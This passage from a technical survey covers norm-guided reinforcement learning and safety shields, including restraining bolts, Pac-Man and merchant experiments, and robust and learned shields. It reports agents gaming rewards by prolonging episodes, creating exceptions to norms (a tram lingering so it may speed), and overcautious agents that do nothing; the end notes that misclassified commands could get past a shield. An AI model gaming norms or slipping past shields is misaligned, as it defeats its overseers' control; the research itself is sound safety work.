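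Delay makes a penalty weaker. If the robot gains its 6 units at once but pays three steps later, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks a penalty of 7 to

7 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.1

and intruding pays again. The penalty would now have to be above 8.2.

A very large penalty can also stop the agent from doing its task if it can break the norm by accident. Suppose a robot earns 6 units of reward per delivery, with a 1% risk of an unintended intrusion each time, and earns nothing by staying at its charging station. A penalty of 500 reduces the average reward per delivery by 5 units, so the robot still makes deliveries. With a penalty above 600, its best policy is never to leave the station. The designer therefore has to choose a penalty between a lower and an upper bound, usually without knowing either in advance.

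### Limiting the expected cost

With a limit d on expected total cost, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the limit. If each violation has a cost of 1, d is the maximum expected number of violations.

If the robot has 100 chances a week to take the short cut and the limit is two intrusions a week, the best policy is to intrude twice, because staying further below the limit brings no extra reward. A common way to learn such a policy is to penalize each violation, raising the penalty while the average number of violations is above the limit and lowering it while the average is below. The algorithm then finds a suitable penalty by itself.

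A single limit also treats all violations alike. The robot could use up its permitted violations to save time and have none left when it has no alternative to breaking a norm. Separate limits for different norms help, but the designer then has to decide how many violations of each are acceptable.

### Letting the supervisor assign the penalties

Neufeld introduced norm-guided reinforcement learning in 2022 in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. In this method, the normative supervisor assigns penalties during training. After each action, its theorem prover checks whether the norms forbade that action in that state. If they did, the agent receives a fixed penalty, and otherwise it receives zero. The supervisor requires the facts that are true in each state, but not a model of what may happen next.

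The agent keeps one set of ratings for its task and another for the norms. It can combine them in a weighted sum, rating each action by

task rating + w × norm rating

or it can compare the norm ratings first and use the task ratings only to break ties. The designer can relax this strict comparison with a threshold. With a penalty of 1 and a threshold of −0.1, for example, all actions with at most 0.1 expected violations (counting later ones for less) tie on the norms. This resembles a limit on expected cost, except that the agent applies it to each decision separately.

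Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best. Doubling it doubles every norm rating and leaves their order unchanged. The strict comparison therefore works with a penalty of any size, but the weighted sum still needs a large enough weight w. At the treatment room, a penalty of 1 would need a weight above 6.

This method handles exceptions well. In a small *Pac-Man* maze, Neufeld first forbade the agent to eat the only ghost and then added an explicit permission. The prover stopped deriving the prohibition, and the newly trained agent ate as many ghosts as one without norms. In a larger maze, permission to eat only the blue ghost had no effect at first, because the agent's input didn't distinguish the two ghosts. With colour added to the input, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

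Penalties work less well for duties that apply only after another duty has been violated. Suppose the robot must wait outside, but if it goes in, it must knock first. It can wait, knock and enter, or enter silently. The prover derives that waiting is obligatory, so both other actions are forbidden. The robot receives the same penalty for either, so it has no reason to knock.

The agent also receives no penalty when norms of different priority conflict, because the weaker norm no longer applies. That is right for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital, but an agent that caused the conflict itself receives no penalty either.

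### Normative restraining bolts

In 2019, De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt, which rewards agents for behaviour that satisfies formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL). *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) introduced a normative version, in which the formulas describe violations and each carries a penalty. For a norm that makes p obligatory when q is true, the violation is F(q ∧ ¬p), which means that at some point q is true and p is not.

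Software translates each formula into an automaton that reads both the facts and the agent's actions. The automaton reaches a final state when the agent breaks the norm. The agent then receives the corresponding penalty, and the automaton resets to detect the next violation. The agent's state includes the states of the automata, so the agent can learn, for example, that a deadline is running.

Neufeld and colleagues tested three sets of norms in the game where a merchant crosses a forest, training the agent for 5,000 episodes on each:

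| Norms | Penalties | What the merchant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | 5 for being in a dangerous area; 120 for not handing over the goods when attacked | to cross the area it can't avoid, hand over its goods, and stay out of the next one |
| Environmentally friendly | 100 for taking wood, refunded if it has none yet | to take wood exactly once |
| Early | 50 for not reaching the market before sunset | to take a shorter, less profitable route |

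Separate penalties preserve the pacifist's duty to hand over its goods, which a single LTL rule would make redundant. The penalty is 5 for entering and surrendering, and 125 for entering and fighting.

Resetting the automata also matters, because without it the merchant would be penalized for the first dangerous area but not the second.

### Why rewarding compliance can backfire

The original restraining bolt would reward the merchant for keeping a norm. But a conditional norm such as "if you are at a tree, don't take wood" counts as kept at every step where there is no tree, so the merchant can collect more reward by making the journey last longer.

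Neufeld and colleagues work this out for a short map with a dangerous area, a rock, a tree and a market. Collecting a resource earns 50 points and delivering it earns another 100. After 15 failed attempts to escape from the bandits, the run ends with a loss of 50. The merchant also earns r points for every step on which it keeps the norm about wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, they compare three plans:

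- Deliver only ore, which takes ten steps and keeps the norm throughout.
- Deliver ore and wood, which breaks the norm once.
- Stay with the bandits for all 15 attempts, keeping the norm on every one.

Delivering only ore beats delivering both ore and wood if r is above 103, and it beats staying with the bandits if r is below 60. No value of r satisfies both conditions, so the merchant either takes the wood or stays with the bandits.

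If a penalty replaces the reward, any penalty above 103 makes delivering only ore the best of the three plans, because staying with the bandits then brings only the final loss of 50. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a summary by two of the researchers, gives a more familiar example of the problem with rewards. A self-driving car rewarded for the rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" would collect that reward wherever there are no pedestrians, and might delay reaching its destination.

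### From a ranking of norms to penalties

The designer of a normative restraining bolt has to find the penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) presents an ordered version in which the designer only ranks the norms and an algorithm derives the penalties. MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent has several rewards at once.

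The hospital robot illustrates what the algorithm has to achieve. Suppose the robot gains at most 6 units of reward by interrupting a consultation, so a penalty of 7 is enough for that norm. Keeping the way clear for beds ranks higher, so the penalty for blocking a bed must exceed the most the robot could gain by it. That is 6 units of reward plus one avoided penalty of 7, or 13 in total, so a penalty of 14 is enough. If blocking one bed could avoid ten interruptions, the penalty would have to be above 76.

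In larger problems, these figures aren't obvious. The agent learns separate ratings for each norm, with every violation counting as −1, and the penalties are the weights used to add these ratings together. The algorithm computes every policy that is best for some choice of weights. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear conditions, then finds the smallest weights that enforce the ranking.

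Neufeld and colleagues also prove that if the norms never conflict, a policy that is optimal for every norm minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 20 steps away counts only 0.12 times as much as one now. Because the ratings are kept separate, the designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the agent.

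AIhub describes a test in which reaching the market by a deadline ranked above staying out of danger. The merchant crossed one dangerous area because it could not leave home otherwise. Later, when it had a choice, it took the safe path even though the dangerous one offered more resources.

Calculating the penalties for just two norms in this small game took up to 256 gigabytes of memory, according to the 2026 paper that extends the method to deep learning.

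### Pac-Man with deep learning

In that paper, from July 2026, Neufeld and colleagues used neural networks and replaced the exact calculation with a search. The maze had 5 by 18 cells, 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that moved at random. The points were the same as in the earlier Pac-Man experiments, and the highest possible score was 1,795. They combined four norms:

- "Vegan" forbids eating either ghost.
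- A permission to eat the blue ghost turns "vegan" into "vegetarian".
- "Hungry" requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, and outranks the ban on eating ghosts.
- "Penalty" requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost.

The two learners, a deep Q-network (DQN) and PPO, each received 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions, along with the states of the automata. They trained for 2.5 million to 20 million steps, depending on the norms.

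To find the penalties, Neufeld and colleagues tried 100 combinations for each set of norms, with values between 50 and 5,000. For every combination, they trained five agents and tested each in 1,000 games. They rated the results by

average score / highest possible score + Σ b^rank × compliance

where compliance is 1 minus the share of possible violations that the agent commits, and the sum runs over the norms. With b = 10 and two ranked norms, the higher norm has a weight of 100, the lower one 10, and the score 1. For the vegan norm alone, violations and score both fell as the penalty rose, until both levelled off. The search picked a penalty of 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth.

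They then trained 20 new agents with the chosen penalties and tested each in 10,000 games. These are the averages per game:

| Norms | Learner | Missed the duty to eat | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
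| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.05 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.02 | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | 0.12 | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry, vegan | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry, vegan | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | DQN | 0.17 | 0.21 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | PPO | 0.05 | 0.40 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 0.12 | 0.86 | 77% | 856 |
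| Hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 0.03 | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

(In the rows without norms, the forbidden ghosts are those that the vegan norm would protect.)

The simple ban worked very well. The vegan agents ate fewer than one ghost per 100 games and won more often than the agents without norms. The vegetarian PPO agent was overcautious. It ate an average of only 0.73 permitted blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without norms, probably because it had trouble telling the ghosts apart.

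When "hungry" and "vegan" conflict, the best Pac-Man can do is eat exactly one ghost. PPO came close, with an average of 1.03. In at least half of its games, DQN neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, so its score never reached 100 in those games. Whether it stalled or died early, it kept both norms only by failing at the game. Both learners did well on the duty to stop after eating a ghost, which PPO missed about three times in 1,000 games and DQN never missed.

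The search doesn't always find the best penalties. For "hungry" and "vegetarian" together, a different set reduced DQN's missed duties to 0.08 per game and its forbidden ghosts to 0.05, but also lowered its score by about 40 points.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents learned the vegan norm even better, with about one violation in 1,000 games. But training failed for the conflicting norms. The penalty for not eating comes long after the missed opportunity, and the agents struggled to connect the two.

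Restraining bolts compare well with methods that plan ahead using a model. Policy fixes left 0.19 violations of the vegan norm per game, and OFTEN-DEEPRL left 0.06. On the vegetarian norm, the three methods performed about the same. Restraining bolts needed more training steps but no model of how the game works.

All these counts come from games played after training. The paper gives no figures for violations during training, but there must have been many, since an agent without norms eats nearly four ghosts per game. The search multiplies these violations because it trains 500 agents for each set of norms, and each agent has to discover the penalties for itself. In a simulator, this takes only computing time, up to about 2,500 core-hours per set of norms, but a hospital could not run such a search on its wards.

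### Why a strict ranking can make an agent do nothing

The 2025 ordered version enforces its ranking strictly, so no gain on a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. Neufeld and colleagues explain why this works poorly in unpredictable surroundings. Suppose a self-driving car's highest norm is to avoid collisions. Staying in the garage is the only way to eliminate the risk of one, so the car will stay there, whatever its passenger wants or the other norms require.

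An agent behaved this way in the 2022 experiments. When it compared norm ratings strictly in the larger maze, Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost.

A moderate value of b avoids this. With b = 10, the search accepts one percentage point less compliance with the higher norm if it gains more than ten points on the norm below. In the test with "hungry" and "vegetarian", larger values of b made Pac-Man slightly better at eating in time but much worse at sparing the orange ghost. The designer still has to choose a number, but b expresses how much more one norm matters than another, which may be easier to discuss than a penalty of 1,637 points.

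### Agents that create their own exceptions

An agent trained with penalties is not penalized when an exception to a norm applies, so it can create the conditions for the exception and then do what the norm would otherwise forbid. Alcaraz called this norm avoidance in March 2026.

One of Alcaraz's examples is a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. Because the tram is rewarded for carrying more passengers, it waits too long at a stop, fills up, and speeds to the next one. A normative restraining bolt would not penalize this, because the tram never breaks the rule as written.

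Using an exception is not always avoidance. Under Alcaraz's definition, the agent has an acceptable excuse in two situations:

- Something outside the agent's control switched the norm off, and the agent can't reach its goal while still doing what the norm asks.
- The agent switched the norm off on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

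(Read literally, the definition requires both conditions, but the examples treat either one as enough.)

The proposed remedies give the agent separate ratings for violations, for the use of exceptions and for reward. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another action would have made that exception less likely. Alcaraz tested three methods, which compare the ratings in a fixed order, on six small examples without chance events:

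| Method | What the agent considers, in order | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | violations, use of exceptions it caused, reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | violations, use of exceptions it caused, goals reached, use of any exception, reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | as Lex-C, but with an excuse for exceptions it caused on a compliant path to another goal | 6 of 6 |

All three methods made the tram leave on time. Lex failed when an obstacle blocked a car's road. The car drove on the pavement, which the exception allowed, although a longer legal route was available. With Lex-C, the car took the longer route.

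Lex-O was the only method to solve a case about a household that shares energy with its neighbours. Sharing leaves the household short of energy, which permits it to buy from the national grid. Under Lex and Lex-C, the household did not buy, because it had caused the shortage itself. Alcaraz considers buying acceptable because sharing was a goal in its own right, but notes that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C.

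Six hand-made examples are a modest test, especially because Alcaraz designed them around the definition. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label the goals. None of the methods handles agents that switch off norms for one another.

### Would a shield stop norm avoidance?

An ordinary shield would not. Alcaraz remarks that norm avoidance is not an issue in safe reinforcement learning, because that field usually deals with plain constraints. But once a designer writes an exception into a shield's rule, the loophole is there too. A rule such as

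G(speeding → late)

lets the tram wait at the stop, since waiting is harmless, and lets it speed afterwards. By the convergence argument, an agent behind a fixed shield learns the best policy that the shield allows. If creating the exception pays, that policy will include it.

The designer can close this loophole by giving the shield a memory. A fact called "overstayed" could become true when the tram waits past its departure time without an outside cause, and remain true until the next stop. The rule would then be

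G(speeding → (late ∧ ¬overstayed))

This is still a safety property, so a shield can enforce it from the start of training. A restraining bolt could attach a penalty to the same fact. Both require the designer to foresee the trick, whereas Alcaraz's methods learn which actions make an exception more likely.

### Using both together

The experiments of 2022 tested penalties and the supervisor's filter separately and in combination. The small maze had 5 by 3 cells, 11 food pellets and one ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

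| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Filter in the test games | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties alone removed about five-sixths of the violations. The filter alone removed all of them but made the Pac-Man agent play much worse, because it had learned to rely on moves that the filter then blocked. Using both gave the highest win rate and only one violation in 1,000 games. The weighted sum and the strict comparison gave the same results here.

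In the larger maze, with two ghosts, the agents ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games with penalties, 43 with the filter and 21 with both. These differences are small, so chance may explain part of them. Still, combining the two makes sense, because an agent that has learned from penalties tends to avoid passages where two scared ghosts could trap it, and the filter blocks avoidable violations that remain in its policy.

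Neufeld added the filter only after training, so the agents that learned from penalties could eat ghosts during training. A hospital robot would need the filter from the start, at least for norms that it must never break. Because the filter would block those violations, the robot would rarely incur the penalties, and the designer would have to penalise it for proposing forbidden actions instead, as with a post-shield. This wouldn't teach the robot duties that arise only after a violation, so it would still have to practise those in a simulator.

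## What if the model behind the shield is missing or wrong?

A shield's guarantee applies to its model of the surroundings, and designers rarely have an exact model. They may use the wrong probabilities, leave out a state or an action, rely on a sensor that mislabels what it detects, or write down the wrong rule. Some shields learn their model from data, but the most useful data would come from the actions the shield is meant to prevent.

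### Four kinds of error

Wrong probabilities are the least harmful model error. A worst-case shield doesn't use probabilities, so its guarantee holds as long as the model lists every possible outcome. A probabilistic shield becomes less accurate. In the corridor, it estimated the risk of going forward from cell 2 at 2%, assuming the robot slips one time in ten. If new floor polish makes the robot slip three times in ten, the true risk is 6%, and the shield allows the move even though its risk exceeds the 5% threshold.

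Small errors in the model also add up over many steps. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a condition for how accurate a learned model must be. With the paper's settings, to estimate the risk over 30 steps to within 0.09, the model's probabilities for a single step must be off by no more than 0.003 in any state.

A missing state, action or outcome is more serious, because the calculation ignores it. If the model of the corridor leaves out that a passing bed can nudge the robot forward, even the worst-case shield lets the robot wait in cell 3, where one nudge puts it on the ramp. The designer can have the robot stop when it observes something the model rules out, but by then it may already be on the ramp. If a software update gives the robot a new action, the shield has no entry for it, and the designer must either block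 it or let it through unchecked.

If a label is wrong, the proof still holds for the labeled situation but not for the real one. If the robot mistakes a queue for a group of people chatting, the shield lets it drive through. Such errors affect the robot's deliberate choices as well as its random ones. Suppose a sensor misses one consultation in 20, so the room is labeled empty on 150 of the robot's 3,000 visits during consultations. If the robot has learned that entering an empty room earns a reward, it enters on about 140 of those visits with ε = 0.1, compared with the 100 intrusions that random picks alone caused without a shield.

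If a shield enforces the wrong rule, it still guarantees that the agent follows that rule. Tests that count violations of the same rule won't reveal the error. Two papers on the submarine game *Seaquest*, both written by Goodall and Belardinelli in the same year, show how easily rules can differ. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, the submarine may surface without a diver if its oxygen has almost run out. In the later paper, surfacing without a diver is always a violation, and so is running out of oxygen. A submarine with no diver and no time left to find one can therefore obey the first rule but must break the second, and more data wouldn't show which rule is right.

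### The shield prevents the data it needs

Data can correct the model's probabilities, and sometimes its labels or list of outcomes. But the agent has to make a move to learn how often it leads to a violation. A cautious shield blocks every move it has no data on, so the agent can't collect that data, while a permissive shield allows such moves, and the resulting violations provide data to correct the model.

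An early response was to start without a shield. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what follows each action. A shield based on an inaccurate world model misclassifies some safe states as unsafe and some unsafe states as safe, which can keep the network from ever learning the difference. The method therefore switches the shield on only once the model's predictions of violations have stopped improving much. This leaves the agent unprotected early in training, when it has learned the least.

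### Testing actions in imagined futures

Goodall and Belardinelli use their shield from the start of training. Their method needs no hand-made model, but an expert has to supply a way of labelling every state, so that the agent receives facts such as "out of oxygen" at each step. When the agent proposes an action, the shield works as follows:

1. The world model generates 512 possible futures that begin with this action, each 15 steps long.
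2. Additional networks, called safety critics, estimate the cost of violations after that point, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps.
3. If at least 99% of the futures contain no violation, the agent carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, a backup policy that has learned only to avoid violations chooses a different one.

The 99% comes from a tolerated risk of 10%, minus a margin of nine percentage points for errors in the estimate, which leaves a risk of 1%. The safety critics matter when a danger lies beyond the simulated steps. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* illustrates this with a robot next to a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. A shield that looks two cells ahead detects only the belt, but a safety critic can learn that stepping onto it is dangerous.

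The later paper tested the method on five Atari games, with 10 million steps of training per game. One of the comparison agents used the same world model without a shield, and another added an automatically adjusted penalty for violations. These are the violations during training:

| Game | No shield | Adjusted penalty | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| *Double Dunk* | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
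| *Enduro* | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| *Seaquest* | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shielded agent committed 21% to 97% fewer violations than the unshielded agent, and its best scores were about as high or higher. But it still committed thousands of violations in every game. In *Enduro*, a car race, an older learning algorithm with no safety mechanism committed only 108,000 violations. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

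Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, because the world model, the safety critics and the backup policy all start from scratch. Their formula for a simpler model, which just counts how often each action has led to each next state, shows how impractical a guarantee would be. With three actions, four possible next states and a confidence of 95%, the agent would need to try each action in a state about 11 million times to bring the error down to 0.003. Fewer tries may be enough, but the 11 million figure applies to the dangerous actions too.

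### Learning from the first thousand episodes

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024) also do without expert labels in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*. Their method, ADVICE, requires only that a violation ends the episode, as a crash does. The agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without a shield. ADVICE then labels a state-action pair as unsafe if it led directly to a crash, and as safe if it led to the goal or came at the start of an episode. It discards all other pairs.

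A neural network learns to turn each labelled pair into a point, placing pairs with the same label close together and pairs with different labels far apart. When the agent proposes an action, ADVICE finds the five stored points nearest to the new pair's point. By default, it accepts the action if at least four of them are safe. Otherwise it tries a range of other actions and substitutes the highest-rated one that passes. If none passes, it carries out the original action anyway.

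ADVICE adjusts the required number of safe neighbours during training. After each episode, it compares the share of recent episodes that ended in a violation with the share over a longer period. ADVICE requires one more safe neighbour if the recent share is unusually high and one fewer if it is unusually low, but always keeps the number between three and five.

If a car starts to skid and crashes a second later, ADVICE labels only the last action as unsafe, even if an earlier one made the crash unavoidable. It can still catch the earlier action if its network represents the two similarly, but nothing ensures that it will. A computed worst-case shield would avoid this weakness by working backwards from the crash to the last moment when the car could have prevented it.

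Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on a simulated car that had to reach goals, press buttons or drive in circles without hitting obstacles. They report that, over five runs per task, ADVICE had about half as many violations as the rival methods. In a separate test of its settings on one task, ADVICE averaged 50 to 58 violations in 1,000 episodes.

However, the main comparison starts at episode 1,000, when ADVICE's shield comes on. Suppose each method has 200 violations before that point, and afterwards ADVICE has 50 and each rival has 100. ADVICE then reduces total violations over training by only one sixth, from 300 to 250. It could compare even less favourably with rivals that discourage violations from the first episode. Switching ADVICE on earlier avoids some initial violations, but its network then has fewer examples to learn from and prevents fewer violations later.

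A shield has to generalise from its examples, as the failure of one rival method showed. That method stored every fatal pair of state and action in a table and blocked any pair close to a stored one. It never blocked an action in any of the tasks, because the car's sensors produced about 32 numbers at each step and two nearly identical combinations never came up.

A shield can also learn from data collected in a different version of the task. After training in a version with randomly placed obstacles, ADVICE more than halved violations in a version with a fixed wall of obstacles, without a new unshielded phase there. The violations it learned from had already happened in the first version, so this arrangement is attractive if that version is a simulation. But interrupting a consultation doesn't end an episode, so a hospital would have to mark violations in the training data.

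### Estimating probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, assumes the designer knows which states exist and which outcomes each action can have, but not the probabilities of those outcomes. The agent counts the outcomes as it trains. Every 1,000 episodes by default, the method uses these counts to estimate a range for each probability and computes a new shield.

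An action's estimated risk is then a range as well. In the paper's example, an action has a risk between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. The method is cautious by default. If no action is safe enough, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

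The corridor shows what it costs to narrow such a range. Suppose the designer knows that the ramp carries a 20% risk, but not how slippery the floor in cell 2 is. The probability of slipping could be almost anything between 0 and 1. With the default settings, after N forward moves and k slips, the range for this probability is

k/(N + 10) to (k + 10)/(N + 10)

For the risk to be at most 5%, the upper end must be no higher than 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the robot slips once in every ten moves, this takes 50 moves, with 5 slips:

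(5 + 10)/(50 + 10) = 0.25

Until then, the shield blocks the move, so the robot can make it only if random actions bypass the shield. The method therefore draws random actions from all available actions, including those the shield forbids. With the default ε of 0.05 and three actions, the robot randomly goes forward on one in 60 visits to cell 2, so it needs about 3,000 visits to collect the 50 moves. Five of these moves end on the ramp, where even the safest choice carries a 20% risk of a violation, so the robot commits about one violation while learning this one probability.

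With this way of exploring, the shield loses its main advantage for norms that the robot must never break. At the treatment-room door, random picks with ε = 0.05 would interrupt 50 consultations in 3,000 visits, as many as without a shield, because the shield would restrict only the robot's deliberate choices. A designer who already knows that entering breaks the norm should block it separately, since there is nothing left to learn about it.

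The experiments used five simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. In most of them, the agent committed about as many violations during training as one whose shield was computed from the true probabilities. After training, the agent's policy led to a violation in 8.3% of episodes when keeping an aircraft away from another one, 4.5% when getting past a predator, 3.6% when avoiding sinkholes, 3.9% when keeping out of a gravity well, and none at a crossroads with one risky and one safe road. Without a shield, the final policy led to a violation in 40.1% of episodes at the crossroads and in 99.2% at the gravity well, although it also earned more reward there.

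Restricting random actions to the allowed ones did not significantly change reward in some environments. In the predator and gravity tasks, however, the agent settled for the first acceptable route and never found better ones.

A cautious shield isn't always the safer choice. In the aircraft task, the agent first found a mediocre route and gathered a lot of data about it. This data narrowed the ranges for that route, so it looked safer than routes the agent hardly knew. The shield kept the agent on it, even though a safer route may have existed.

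A shield with good estimates can also fail if its horizon is too short. The risky road at the crossroads was 100 steps long, with a small danger at each step. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, it let the agent take that road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in a violation, the same as without a shield. When it looked 100 steps ahead, no episodes ended in a violation.

### Preparing for a range of models

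The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (June 2026) uses only data collected before training. It limits the risk over a whole run, assuming the worst probabilities that fit the data.

Using the average of the data instead can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the designer tests ten forward moves from cell 2 and the robot never slips. If the true probability of slipping is 0.1, this happens about 35% of the time. A shield based on the average would then treat the move as free of risk. The standard 95% interval for ten tests without a slip runs from 0 to 0.31, so the worst-case risk is about 6%, and a robust shield with a limit of 5% would not let the robot make the move outright. After 100 tests with ten slips, the upper end of the interval falls to about 0.18 and the worst-case risk to 3.5%, which is within the limit.

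Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows stays within the risk limit, provided the true probabilities lie in the estimated ranges. They set the ranges to contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. With more data, the ranges narrow and, under stated conditions, the best policy the shield allows approaches the best safe policy.

Data alone can't rule out a missing outcome, since a rare event may not have happened yet. A common solution is to assume that every possible outcome has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1% and the robot has stayed in cell 2 every time it was tested waiting there, the 95% interval excludes any other outcome after 368 tests. A complete model needs more tests, because the method has to divide its 5% chance of error among all the intervals. If the probability that a passing bed nudges the robot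 is only 0.1%, the assumption is false, and it is wrong to conclude that the robot always stays in the cell.

The experiments covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pac-Man game, with up to 20,000 samples of every action in every state. The robust shields met their safety limits. With small and medium amounts of data, shields based on averages often missed those limits, even though the agents earned high rewards. With very little data, the ranges were so wide that in some cases no robust shield existed.

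Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report the share of safe episodes rather than the number of violations. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and a policy with a 5% risk of a violation per episode has a 46% chance of completing all 15 without one. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for safety than these tests.

The samples came from a simulator, where violations do no harm, but this resolves the circularity only if the simulator is accurate. The 95% confidence accounts for sampling error, but not for differences between the simulated hospital and the real one. Measurements of the floor can be used to simulate how often a robot slips, but it is harder to estimate how often patients arrive early or visitors step in front of the robot.

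### What happens when the shield changes

The usual convergence argument assumes that the same proposed action always has the same effect, so it doesn't cover a shield that changes. In the experiments in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reward dropped after the shield's first update in three of the five environments because the agent faced a different set of allowed actions. Reward recovered as the agent adapted.

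More frequent updates helped in some tasks and hurt in others. In the predator task, the agent's average reward was about −11 with an update every 250 episodes and 6 with an update every 2,000. The more frequent updates also produced more unsafe final policies. In the sinkhole task, the agent earned more reward with the frequent updates.

The argument can apply again once the shield stops changing, if the agent still explores enough and its learning rate has not fallen too far. The estimated probabilities converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The shield then stops changing, unless an action's true risk lies exactly on a threshold, where tiny changes in the estimate can keep switching the action between allowed and forbidden. But an agent can't keep trying dangerous actions without causing violations.

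Bethell and colleagues derive a bound on the long-term loss of reward under ADVICE. The bound includes a lasting term for misclassified actions and a term that disappears as the required number of safe neighbours settles at its best value, but they don't prove that the number will settle. In their tests on one task, it changed 2 to 116 times on average, depending on how many past episodes ADVICE compared.

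The robust shield avoids the problem because the designer computes it once and keeps it fixed during training. A hospital that collects new data could recompute the shield between training periods and then retrain the robot.

### Larger models and easier tools

Leaving out irrelevant features is the most effective way to keep a model small. Suppose the robot can be in 5 cells, with 100 battery levels and 50 delivery addresses, for a total of 25,000 states. If the rule concerns only the doorway, the shield needs just the 5 cells. But if a weak battery also weakens the brakes, a model that leaves out the battery level has the wrong probabilities or omits a possible outcome.

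The models in the experiments are far smaller than the billions of states that *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions. For a billion states with three actions each, the risk values would take up 24 gigabytes at eight bytes per value, not counting the transitions. Symbolic methods can avoid such lists by describing many states with one formula, for example "cell 4 is dangerous at every battery level". This works well if the model has a regular structure. Billions of states is probably a limit for the calculation in favourable cases, not a size at which agents have already learned behind shields.

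Pranger and Könighofer, who also co-wrote that overview, have software that is limited to small models, and they plan to use symbolic methods to overcome this limit. Their tool Tempest computes probabilistic shields, and the Tempestpy library, released in June 2026, mainly saves programming work. Previously, users had to extract the table of allowed actions from Tempest's output and write their own code to connect it to a learning algorithm. Now a short Python script computes the risks once, stores them and makes the connection. Users can then try different risk thresholds on the stored values without repeating the calculation.

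Outside the grid worlds that the software models automatically, the user still has to write a model in a specialised language, and code that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. If that code outputs "no queue" when there is one, Tempestpy will apply a correctly computed shield to the wrong state.

### From simulations to people

The experiments with learned and robust shields all took place in simulations, and most of the shields' rules concerned collisions or other physical dangers. Pranger and Könighofer note that reinforcement learning research has rarely used shields so far, which they attribute to the lack of convenient software and the effort of building models. They plan to generate models automatically for Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator, and for a library of environments with several agents.

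Even with better software, designers of a shield for the hospital lobby would still have to model how visitors move, when a group counts as a queue, and what visitors might do when a robot approaches. A worst-case model may leave the robot no allowed action, as with the lobby queues, and a model based on recorded movements may fail because people behave differently once the robot is there.

Agents built on language models pose a related problem because they can act by writing text or computer commands, and there is no short list of these. To use a computed shield, a designer would have to sort every possible command into a limited number of actions, such as "read a patient's file" or "send a message". A command put in the wrong category would get past the shield, just as the robot passes through a queue it doesn't recognise.
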